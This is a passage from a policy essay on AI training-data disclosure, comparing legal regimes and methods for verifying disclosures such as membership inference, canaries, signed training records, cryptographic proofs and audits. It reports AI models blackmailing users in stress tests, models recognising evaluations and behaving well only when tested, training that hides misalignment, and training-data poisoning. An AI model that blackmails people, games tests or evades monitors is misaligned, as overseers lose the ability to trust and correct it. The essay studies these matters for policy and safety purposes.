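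Confidential filing would help less with free speech. *What you don't know can hurt you*, from the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, says that under *Stolfi*, reports to the government face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they require a political or ideological statement. A confidential report on fiction about AI should therefore face a less strict test. A report on extremist texts might still face strict scrutiny, since companies also filed their AB 587 reports with the state. Keeping the report from the public would make it less embarrassing for the developer, but the developer would still have to make the same judgements about which texts to count.

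The Supreme Court may change these rules. In its petition for review, PhRMA (2026) asks whether a state can justify a reporting duty merely by saying that customers know less about a product than its maker does. It also asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. xAI supported the petition in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Scherer (2026) reports in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* that the court asked the federal government for its opinion in June 2026.

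### The European Union

California's AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, so companies have to ask a court to protect their secrets. The EU AI Act deals with secrets in advance, so providers can leave the exact mixture of their data out of the public summary. Article 78 also requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets in the information providers give them. A developer could therefore give the AI Office the exact mixture without revealing it to rivals.

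EU law defines a trade secret much as American law does, but the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows laws that require companies to disclose information in the public interest. A figure's status as a trade secret therefore does not by itself rule out a duty to disclose it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, the freedom to run a business and freedom of expression, and a court would ask whether a disclosure duty limits these rights more than its purpose justifies. A duty to publish rounded shares and send exact ones only to the AI Office would be easier to defend than a duty to publish everything.

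European disclosure rules could also affect the American dispute, because a trade secret loses its protection once its owner publishes it anywhere. If the Commission added rounded category shares to its template, a developer that published them for a model sold in Europe could no longer claim those figures as secrets in California. The developer could still object on free-speech grounds, since the First Amendment protects a company from being forced to repeat even widely known facts.

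## Can anyone check that a disclosure is true?

In a category report, a developer claims that it trained the model on the data it lists, that it trained on nothing else, and that the category shares are right. The developer in the mock entry reported that fiction about AI made up 0.2% of its 10 trillion distinct tokens, or 20 billion. Suppose it also trained on an archive of robot stories containing another 20 billion tokens and left the archive out of the report. It would have trained on everything it listed and counted that text correctly, but the true share of fiction about AI would be 0.4%.

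Omissions are the hardest to check. Shen and colleagues point out that someone who already has a particular text can test whether a developer left it off the list, but verifying that a list is complete is very difficult without knowing what to look for. They also consider the general figures that California requires too vague to check with access to the model alone. The better methods need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

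### Testing a finished model from outside

Membership inference works because a model usually predicts a text slightly better if it has trained on that text. A tester gives the model a text and measures the probability the model assigns to each token. In the strongest versions, the tester also trains *reference models*, some with the text and some without, to find out how much difference the text makes.

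For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters to see how well a test could detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They scored the test by how often it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. On models trained with a single pass through their data, the test never reached 70%, and on the largest it scored 55.3%. Outsiders can't afford to train even one reference model the size of a leading commercial system, so their tests will probably do worse.

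Tests that need less computation do little better than guessing. *Excess Separability* (2026) compared several on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they performed barely above chance. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), one method found 2.5 times as many training texts as guessing would in a model with 70 million parameters, but its advantage shrank on larger models. Some earlier papers reported scores of around 80%. According to Hayes and colleagues, those papers compared training texts with texts published after training ended, so the tests may partly have been detecting how recent a text was.

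A model sees most documents only a few times among trillions of tokens, so each leaves a faint trace. The web is also full of near-copies. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that these blur what counts as being in the training data, because a page outside the corpus may share most of its wording with a page inside it.

Repetition makes detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the detection score rose from 62.0% to 74.4%. If this holds for larger models, outsiders have the best chance of detecting the text that a developer repeated most. That text's share of the raw data also most understates its role in training.

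Limited access also makes disclosures hard to check. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that most tests need the model's full output probabilities, which are usually unavailable. The paper's own test needs only the text a model writes. On five open models, it did about as well as tests that use probabilities, but those tests are themselves weak. Researchers can also measure a test's accuracy only on models whose training data they know. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) names OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 as the only open models with complete data for pretraining, midtraining and post-training.

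Testing a whole dataset is much easier, because thousands of faint signals can add up to a clear one. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes this method, called *dataset inference*. The tester scores many texts from the suspect dataset and many from a comparison set that the model has never seen, then checks whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. The two sets must otherwise be alike. For example, a science fiction publisher could compare its published stories with unpublished ones by the same authors, but not with another publisher's westerns.

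According to *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), a positive result from dataset inference is good evidence that the developer used the dataset, but a negative result is inconclusive. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that doesn't need the model's output probabilities, but the tester must be able to fine-tune the model.

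None of these tests can measure what share of a training corpus a category makes up. Even a perfect test would show only which of the tester's own robot stories were in the corpus. It would not count the robot stories the tester doesn't have, or the trillions of tokens about other things.

### Stronger evidence about single texts

A rightsholder who wants to convince a judge also needs to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a model was trained on a text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (2024) argues that ordinary membership inference can't establish this, because nobody can observe how the same model would have responded to the text if it had not been trained on it. The paper makes exceptions for random text planted for this purpose, watermarked data and text that a tester can extract from the model.

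Planted text of this kind is called a *canary*. Suppose the owner of a forum picks one of 1,000 random strings and posts it before any crawler visits. If a model assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the odds of this happening by luck are 1 in 1,000. The owner could use this result to refute a developer's claim to have excluded the forum. But training on a string once might not raise its probability enough to detect, so a failed test would not show that the developer was telling the truth.

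*Extraction* means getting a model to reproduce a text word for word. Extracting a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model trained on it. But Shen and colleagues note that a model can retain text that nobody manages to extract, and can sometimes produce a passage it never trained on by joining fragments from elsewhere. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily membership inference could detect it, so one test may detect a text that the other misses.

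### Estimating the mixture from the tokenizer

Outsiders can estimate the shares of different kinds of text in a developer's data by examining the model's *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. The developer builds it before training the model, usually by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly computer code, strings common in code merge early. The order of the merges is therefore a rough record of what the sample contained.

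*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this record to infer the proportions of different kinds of text in a tokenizer's training data. The method was precise on tokenizers built from known mixtures of languages, programming languages and broad sources. For commercial models of the time, it produced estimates of 39% non-English text in the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 60% code in the data for those of GPT-3.5 and Claude.

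The method would probably not work for behaviour-relevant categories. Code and French have distinctive strings of characters, but a story about a murderous computer uses mostly the same words as a story about a human murderer. A tokenizer also reflects only the text used to build it, which may not be the training corpus. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, extends GPT-3.5's, so part of it reflects OpenAI's data and not Meta's. Tokenizers also contain no information about post-training or about how often text was repeated in training. The newer tests described above again concern particular texts and datasets, and none of them estimates how much of a corpus is about a given subject.

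### Sampling the stored corpus

An auditor with access to the developer's storage can check the shares directly by drawing documents at random and labelling them. If 0.3% of documents belong to a category, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 300 of them, and 95% of such samples will give an estimate between 0.27% and 0.33%. Weighting the documents by length would turn the estimate into a share of tokens.

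At a minute per document, labelling this sample by hand would take one person about 1,700 hours. An auditor who used a classifier instead would have to correct for its errors, as the developer does. But exposing a serious misstatement takes much less work. If the developer reported 0.1% and the true figure was 0.3%, a sample of 10,000 documents would contain about 30 examples instead of the expected 10, a gap that chance would very rarely produce.

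The same approach is almost useless for finding a handful of documents. Suppose someone has hidden 250 among 10 billion, roughly the number that was enough to poison the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A sample of 100,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including any particular document, so the chance that it includes at least one of the 250 is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.25%

For a 95% chance of drawing one, the auditor would need about 120 million documents, and would then have to recognise it.

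The auditor also has to choose the sample, or the developer could supply a flattering one. A larger problem is that the stored files may not be the ones that trained the model. The developer with the secret archive of robot stories could show an auditor a corpus without it, and every sample would support the reported 0.2%.

### Linking the corpus to the model

A developer can at least *commit* to the entire contents of its corpus at a point in time, without revealing any of them, by publishing a single hash. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, which it publishes.

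An auditor can then pick document numbers at random and ask to see those documents. For a corpus of 10 billion documents, the developer proves that each requested document belongs to the committed set by supplying 34 other hashes. The developer can't swap out any of the requested documents, because it published its commitment before it knew which ones the auditor would choose.

The commitment still doesn't show that the model trained on this corpus. A verifier could find out by repeating the whole training run, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this unworkable because it would cost too much and developers would not hand over what it requires. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a cheaper check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the code and *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved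 during training). The developer must also use the dataset's hashes to calculate the random number that sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. If the developer later changes even one document in the record, the recorded order no longer matches the hashes.

The verifier would then test whether the checkpoints fit the claimed order of the training data. This works because models predict a text unusually well just after training on it, though the effect fades. Checking 1% of the texts would add about 1.3% to the computation used for the run. The verifier would also retrain a few stretches, particularly any that looked suspicious, and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

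Choi and colleagues tested this method mainly on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of text. It worked well for detecting when a developer had skipped some of the declared data. Undeclared data was harder to detect, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of a text without having the text. When the researchers added 50% more text to one of the 18 segments of a training run, the memory test showed nothing unusual, but retraining that segment revealed the addition. The method would still miss small additions.

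It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance. The verifier must be able to see the data, the code and the model. Records of this kind can be forged. Researchers have defeated earlier schemes, and Choi and colleagues present theirs as an initial proposal and don't prove that it is secure.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) made the record much harder to falsify by writing it during training. For every update to the model, a program on the developer's machines signs an entry containing fingerprints of the parameters before and after the update and a hash of the text used. Each entry depends on the one before it, so a changed entry no longer matches those that follow. The program also reruns a random 1% of updates to confirm that the declared text produces the recorded change. If undeclared text had altered 300 updates, the reruns would have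 a 95% chance of including at least one.

In Liu and Sharma's experiments, their system detected added, missing and substituted text almost every time at the amounts that matter for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' statistical check could not reliably detect the additions. Training with the system took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two chips, which is very small by commercial standards. Liu and Sharma nevertheless describe their system as the first of its kind shown to be practical at a billion parameters.

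This method is the most promising answer so far to the problem of omitted data. It works only if the developer cannot tamper with a program running on its own machines, which Liu and Sharma state as an assumption. The verifier also needs the model's exact starting state, so a commercial developer would need an unbroken chain from pretraining to the released model. The experiments covered pretraining, and nobody has yet shown that the method works through a long stage of reinforcement learning.

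A record like this would also help check effective shares, because a document the developer had trained on five times would appear five times as often in a random sample of the text used in the updates.

### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing the private data it used. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used such proofs to design something close to the ideal check for a category report. The developer publishes hashes of the dataset and the model, with a proof that training on that dataset produced the model. Anyone can then ask for a calculation on the hidden dataset, such as a count of the documents that a published classifier flags. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

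In principle, this would test all three claims, although the count would include the classifier's mistakes. The researchers demonstrated it on small models. Audits cost as little as $10 for a model that recommends films and $108 for one that classifies images. The method doesn't protect against poisoned data, because it proves only which data the developer used.

Proofs take far longer for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of current systems, reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one data-centre chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for another system, with a final proof that a laptop can check in under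 0.2 seconds.

Pretraining is even harder to prove, because it changes every parameter and takes many more steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model, and describes proving the full training of a large language model as prohibitively expensive. Even if the overhead were only a thousandfold, as it is for LoRA fine-tuning, proving a three-month run would take about 250 years on the same hardware.

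Liang and colleagues have a more limited method, which lets a developer prove how well a finished model predicts a text. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This would solve the access problem in membership inference, since an auditor could get a trustworthy score for any text without seeing the model. But it wouldn't make the tests more accurate, and the proof doesn't cover what data the developer used.

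Proofs may be more practical for checking category shares than for checking training. Of the models Liang and colleagues tested, the one with the fastest proof had a little over 1 billion parameters, and proving its output for 512 tokens took 41 seconds. If proving a classifier's label for a hidden document took about as long, a developer could prove the labels for a random sample of 100,000 short documents in 47 days on one chip, or in about a day on 50. The auditor would learn how many documents the classifier flagged without reading any of them. This would suit a developer that won't let outsiders see its data, but the auditor would still need other evidence that the model had trained on the committed corpus.

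### Trusted hardware

Some recent chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. They also produce *attestations*, which are signed statements of what software is running. An outsider can check these with the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now extends from the main processor to the AI chips and the connections between them.

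*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used this hardware to attest several facts about a model, including how an attribute is distributed across a dataset. The paper's example is word length, but the program could also run a classifier and count categories. A separate attestation shows that a model with a certain hash was trained on a dataset with a certain hash. Together, these attestations would cover all three claims for that training run.

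The overhead was under 11% for common operations but higher for measuring a large dataset. Calculating the distribution for a collection of unpublished novels took 577 minutes when the system read the text from disk and checked each record, and 332 minutes without the checks. When the text fitted into protected memory, the checks added almost no time. The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters and fine-tuned others with up to 8 billion.

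Doing an entire large training run in this way remains difficult. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says it is often impractical where only the main processor has a sealed area, as in much existing equipment. Its method instead uses a small trusted component to recheck samples of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system for fine-tuning, which records evidence during the run and recalculates selected parts afterwards.

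Trusted hardware is much faster than cryptographic proof, but verifiers have to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not consider physical attacks on the machines, which is a serious gap when the developer being checked controls the site where they are kept. An attestation also covers only the model whose hash it contains, so someone must check that the developer didn't train the model further before release.

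### Whistleblowers, penalties and lawsuits

Employees sometimes know what these methods struggle to establish. An engineer who assembled the final mixture would know if the report left out an archive of robot stories, and a company that sold the archive might notice too. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to rely on complaints from data workers, suppliers and consumers. These people could expose a large omission, but few of them would know whether a share was 0.2% or 0.4%. Secrecy measures like xAI's also limit how many people could speak up.

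Penalties encourage a developer to be accurate only if someone might catch a false disclosure. The EU's fines for misleading the AI Office are a strong deterrent if the Office can inspect the corpus or hear from a witness. California's penalties are much weaker. Shen and colleagues put the maximum under its Unfair Competition Law at $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue, but they must show that the faulty disclosure itself cost them money, and they can't collect the civil penalty.

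Rivals have more to gain from exposing a false statement. POM Wonderful, a juice company, sued Coca-Cola over Coca-Cola's claims about pomegranate juice, and an AI company could also challenge a competitor that misrepresented its training data. But fully disclosing sources can invite copyright claims that would cost far more than a fine for saying too little. Disclosing what share of the data each category makes up carries less of this risk because it doesn't name anyone's work.

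In American lawsuits, *discovery* lets each side demand relevant evidence from the other. Shen and colleagues mention a case in which a court let data owners inspect a developer's training data. They warn that a simple search for matching words would miss paraphrases and translations, so even an inspector with full access might not find everything.

A court can question whether a developer's list of training data is complete. Authors' and publishers' copyright claims often depend on which works a developer used, and Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training data for its AI tool. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that at a hearing in September 2026, the federal judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge's doubt doesn't prove that Meta left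 anything out, but the list was implausible enough that Meta's lawyer had to answer questions about it in court, without an outside test first finding a tenth issue.

But discovery is slow and covers only what is relevant to the case. A magazine publisher has no reason to ask how much fiction about AI a developer used. A false category report would come under the same scrutiny only if someone had grounds to sue over it.

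### The methods compared

| Method | Was the listed data used? | Was anything else used? | Are the shares right? | Largest scale shown, or main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Weak evidence for single texts, better for whole datasets | Can expose a suspected omission | No | Close to guessing on single texts in models of up to 12 billion parameters |
| Canaries and extraction | Strong evidence, if the model reproduces or recognises the text | Can expose a suspected omission | No | Failure proves nothing |
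| Tokenizer analysis | No | No | Only for languages, code and broad sources | Commercial models up to 2024 |
| Random sample of the stored corpus | No | No | Yes for the stored text, unless the category is very rare | About 1,700 hours to label 100,000 documents |
| Training record, partly rerun | Yes | Large additions only | Yes, if the auditor also samples the data | Mainly 124 million parameters; 1.3% extra computing, plus reruns |
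| Signed record of every update | Yes | Yes, if the developer can't tamper with the program | Yes, if the auditor also samples the data | 2.02 billion parameters; up to 19% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Yes, for the training they cover | Yes, as a classifier counts them | Small image and recommendation models; single steps of LoRA fine-tuning up to 13 billion parameters |
| Trusted hardware | Yes | Yes, for the attested run | Yes, as a classifier counts them | Training at 124 million parameters, fine-tuning at 8 billion |
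| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they worked with the data | Yes, for omissions they know about | Only if they have seen internal figures | Depends on someone coming forward |
| Court discovery | Yes, for text relevant to the case | Can expose omissions relevant to the case | Only if the shares are in dispute | Needs a lawsuit |

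## Which form of disclosure would work best?

How much checking a disclosure needs depends on what the developer discloses and to whom. A developer could publish a table showing what share of its training data falls into each category, file that table confidentially with a regulator, or let an auditor inspect the data and publish only an opinion. It could instead report what it filtered, repeated or added to shape behaviour, and why. Or the law could require only tests of the finished model, with no disclosure of training data.

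An incident like Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts is a good way to compare these options. Suppose the developer in the mock entry finds that its new model threatens users in similar tests, and investigators suspect that the fiction about AI in its training data contributed to this behaviour.

A useful disclosure would help investigators tell apart the possible explanations for a behaviour such as blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues mainly attributed Claude's blackmail to gaps in its safety training, but they also considered whether some part of post-training, including training unrelated to safety, had encouraged it by accident. Fiction would be a likely cause only if safety training had left a gap.

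### A public table of shares

Investigators would learn from a public table that fiction about AI made up 0.4% of the developer's training tokens. They couldn't conclude much from this, because nobody knows what share is normal or how much of this fiction it takes to change a large model. If other companies published tables too, investigators could check whether models trained on more of it made more threats. But the models would also differ in size, post-training and the rest of their training data, so comparing a dozen of them would reveal little about the fiction's effect.

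Disclosing what the training data contains could even mislead readers about which model behaves worse. One of Tice and colleagues' models was trained on billions of extra tokens about misbehaving AIs, yet after post-training it made fewer bad choices than the model trained without them.

Most advocates of public disclosure want something closer to a list of ingredients. Transparency Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* offers a template with 16 fields for each dataset, mostly about ownership, licences, dates and personal information. Its suggested dataset categories include "web text" and "books", so a novel about a murderous robot and a cookbook could both be listed as "books". The group wants outside auditors to verify these declarations and hopes business customers will come to demand them as a mark of quality.

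The Knight First Amendment Institute defends California's law on the broader ground that AI companies shouldn't decide what the public learns about their systems. That argument would also support a table of category shares, but the institute doesn't ask for one.

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed requiring developers to report specifically on the categories of training data that shape model behaviour. The closest proposal may be *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models and datasets, which calls for quantitative summaries of datasets too large for people to inspect by hand. Researchers who worry about how text about AI affects models have mostly proposed changing the data. Tice and colleagues, for instance, recommend that developers add examples of AIs behaving well.

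### A confidential filing

A developer could give a regulator exact figures for each training stage, along with definitions and sample documents it would not want to publish. The regulator could ask questions that readers of a public table can't, such as whether the developer had trained a similar model without repeating the fiction. The regulator could also compare exact filings from several companies.

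The filing would cost the developer about as much to prepare as a public table. The regulator would need staff who could interpret it, and Shen and colleagues write that government agencies have few AI experts, if any. The most likely failure is that nobody reads the filing until something goes wrong. According to published accounts, the AI Office's first formal questions about training data were about copyright, so the office might not examine category shares for a long time.

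Even an unread filing would have some value in the case of the threats, because it would record the figures before anyone had a reason to distort them. After an incident, a developer might rather blame novelists than its own safety training. A public table would also record the figures in advance, and outside researchers could check the developer's story against it without the regulator's help.

### An auditor's opinion

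*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The paper's cost figures are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access to training data | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
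| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about training | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Parts of the data | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, and problems outside the parts examined |
| 3 | Several years | All the data | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | All the data, with tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

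Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level of audit for all frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. A first-level audit would add little to a category table, because the auditor would accept the developer's figures. A second-level auditor could sample the data, but would probably miss an archive of robot stories that the developer had hidden.

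An auditor with enough access could investigate the threats by reading internal test results and interviewing the people who chose the data. Under this proposal, a company can publish only a summary or a redacted report, while its board and executives, and sometimes regulators, see the full version. An outside researcher who doubted that fiction caused the threats would have to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

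An accurate audit of one model can also mislead people about a developer's other models. Developers keep many versions, including internal ones and ones made for particular customers. Suppose the threats came from a version fine-tuned on science fiction for a games company. An audit of the main model's corpus would not cover that fine-tuning data.

A company that chooses its own auditor may pick a lenient one. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models and engage external evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that these evaluators would not be allowed to have financial ties to the company, and that a system for rating and assigning them would discourage companies from shopping around. The evaluators would publish a review of the developer's own evaluations and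 risk reports, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also wants legislation to cover evaluators who work inside laboratories with access similar to employees'. He writes that Anthropic has already begun working with some. Such an evaluator might be the best person to investigate the threats, because she could look up how the developer mixed its data and ask the engineers why. But none of Amodei's five principles for legislation requires developers to disclose training data, so she might never look at the fiction unless someone asked her to.

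In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down. This is a good reason to distrust evaluators whom a company invites and can dismiss, but it applies less to evaluators who are required by law and assigned by someone outside the company.

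### A report of decisions

A more detailed list of contents would not satisfy Orr, because it still wouldn't explain the developer's choices. For example, he cites research suggesting that the way crawlers choose pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A table of category shares would show the result of this bias but not the cause.

A report of decisions would tell investigators more about the threats. The developer might have to write that it trained on its fiction three times because this made small trial models write better prose, that it never tested the effect on behaviour, and that it added stories about well-behaved AIs as a precaution. Investigators would then know that nobody had examined the repetition for safety, and that there were trial models trained on other mixtures, which they could ask the developer to test.

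Kutasov and colleagues' account is close to a voluntary report of this kind. It covers what they suspected, what they tried and what failed, including details that no table of categories would capture. Their most efficient remedy was a set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its principles more closely. The rate of misconduct was about 1% with that step and 19% without it, yet both versions of the data would look the same in a category table.

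The main danger is that companies would write flattering accounts. Orr says that dataset documentation tends to reconstruct a messy process afterwards as a tidy, linear one. Orr and Crawford interviewed dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets* and found that the creators relied on shortcuts, had limited resources and were ambivalent about who was accountable for the result. Few companies would volunteer that they had repeated a collection of novels because it was the only clean one available at the time.

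Better disclosure forms may not be enough. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviews 59 academic works on tools for documenting datasets and finds that the tools tend to be too general and to reflect their creators' needs. California's law already requires developers to say why they cleaned their data, and OpenAI answered with a phrase about improving performance. Developers would find it harder to evade specific questions such as "Which sources did you use more than twice?" and "Did you test the effect on behaviour, and what did you find?" They could also keep a dated log during training, which an auditor could compare with the final report.

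Answering such questions would mostly take staff time. But a full answer would help competitors more than a few category shares would, because competitors could copy a technique such as the rewriting step. A developer might therefore want to publish the decision and the test result but give the exact method only to a regulator or auditor.

### Testing the model and leaving the data alone

Tests revealed the threats and none of the other options would have, so a regulator that could require only one of these options would have good reason to choose tests. Shen and colleagues support this view with an example about bias. A developer can give under-represented groups more weight during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. The AI Futures Project's view that pretraining has only a minority influence on alignment is another reason to test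 the model rather than count what went into it.

Industry critics of disclosure would require even less. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that many proposed transparency rules would burden startups while doing little for users. He suggests a short fact sheet with the model's release date, its knowledge cut-off date, its languages, the company's location, links to its terms, and scores on standard benchmarks. The sheet doesn't cover the composition of the training data. Perault would require benchmarks only if they were well established and uncontroversial, which might exclude a test of whether a model resorts to blackmail.

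Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants much stronger testing, considers existing transparency laws insufficient, and thinks the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework in which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule would have little force unless the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

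Test results can also be misleading when the developer has trained the model to pass the tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

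Training data may also help a model recognise when it is being tested. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that in some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that it was in a test, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this more than 80% of the time. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, thought this was probably because Sonnet 4.5 had encountered misalignment evaluations during training. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. So even a regulator that relied on testing would still need to ask whether the developer had trained the model on anything resembling the tests.

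Testing alone also doesn't show what causes bad behaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the researchers who run these stress tests can't fully explain why the behaviour appears. Regulators may not need an explanation if they only want to block the release of a model that threatens people, but the developer needs one if it wants the next model to be better.

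### The options compared

| Option | Main users | What it might change | Main cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public table of shares | Outside researchers, journalists, evaluators | Which tests outsiders run, and whether developers measure their data at all | Labelling, and some loss of secrecy | Readers treat a share as a safety score |
| Confidential filing | Regulators | Which questions regulators ask | Labelling, and expert staff at the regulator | Nobody acts on it |
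| Auditor's opinion | Regulators, company boards, business customers | How accurate developers' statements are | From $300,000 to several million dollars a year | The audit covers the wrong data, or the public learns too little |
| Report of decisions | Evaluators, safety researchers, other developers | Whether developers test the effects of their choices | Staff time, and exposure of techniques | Vague or flattering answers |
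| Tests only | Regulators, customers | Whether a dangerous model reaches the market | Evaluators' time and computing | The model behaves well only in the tests |

For the model that makes threats, a report of decisions would be the most useful disclosure about data. To choose between the explanations, investigators would need to know what the developer did in post-training and whether it had tested the effects, and only this report would have describing both as its main purpose. It could include category shares as supporting figures. On their own, those shares would help more before an incident, when evaluators were deciding what to test.

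To find out whether the fiction was responsible, someone would have to train the model with and without it. The developer could do this with small models. Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 each, so a handful would cost less than the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates. A small model might not respond to fiction as a large one does, but the result would be better evidence than any percentage. None of the five options would require the developer to run this experiment, although a report of decisions would at least show that it hadn't.

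### Helping attackers

Disclosure might help someone plant harmful documents in a future model's training data. Souly and colleagues showed that planted documents can work, but whether disclosure would make this easier is conjecture. The risk also depends on what developers disclose. The share of training data in each category would be of little use to an attacker because it doesn't reveal where the text came from. A list of websites would be more useful, and the European form already has a field for one.

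A carelessly written report of decisions could help an attacker more than any other form of disclosure. If a developer wrote that it trained five times on the highest-rated threads from a particular forum, an attacker would know to post there and try to get high ratings. Publishing the exact terms in a blocklist would show attackers which words to avoid. The developer could avoid both problems by publicly describing the kind of source and the purpose of the filter, and giving the names and rules only to the regulator or auditor.

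### Removing text to improve a number

There is no documented case of a developer deleting fiction or safety research to make a disclosure look better. But food companies have responded to labelling rules in perverse ways, and filtering out such material is technically easy. Transformer describes one proposal to filter out all "AI villain data", which would include science fiction as well as research papers and news coverage about misalignment.

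A developer could have a good reason to remove some writing about AI safety from its training data. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because it had read transcripts from that research. Alek Westover of Redwood argues for filtering out discussions of security measures as well, because a model that had to work out for itself how to get around them would be more likely to make mistakes and get caught. However, a model that has read no safety research may be less useful to safety researchers.

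A category table would not show whether a developer had removed text for reasons like these or just to improve the figures. A report of decisions would require the developer to explain its reasons. A developer could also improve the figures without changing the model by relabelling or reprocessing its data, which Shen and colleagues warn companies may do in response to transparency rules.

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs improved behaviour much more than filtering text out, and doing both brought no clear further benefit. The additions lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. A table that listed such additions separately would give developers some credit for them. But it would miss another approach that Transformer mentions, in which the developer labels stories about AI as "good" or "bad" so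 that the model learns the difference. Labelling could change the model's behaviour without changing any of the shares in the table.

### Stigma

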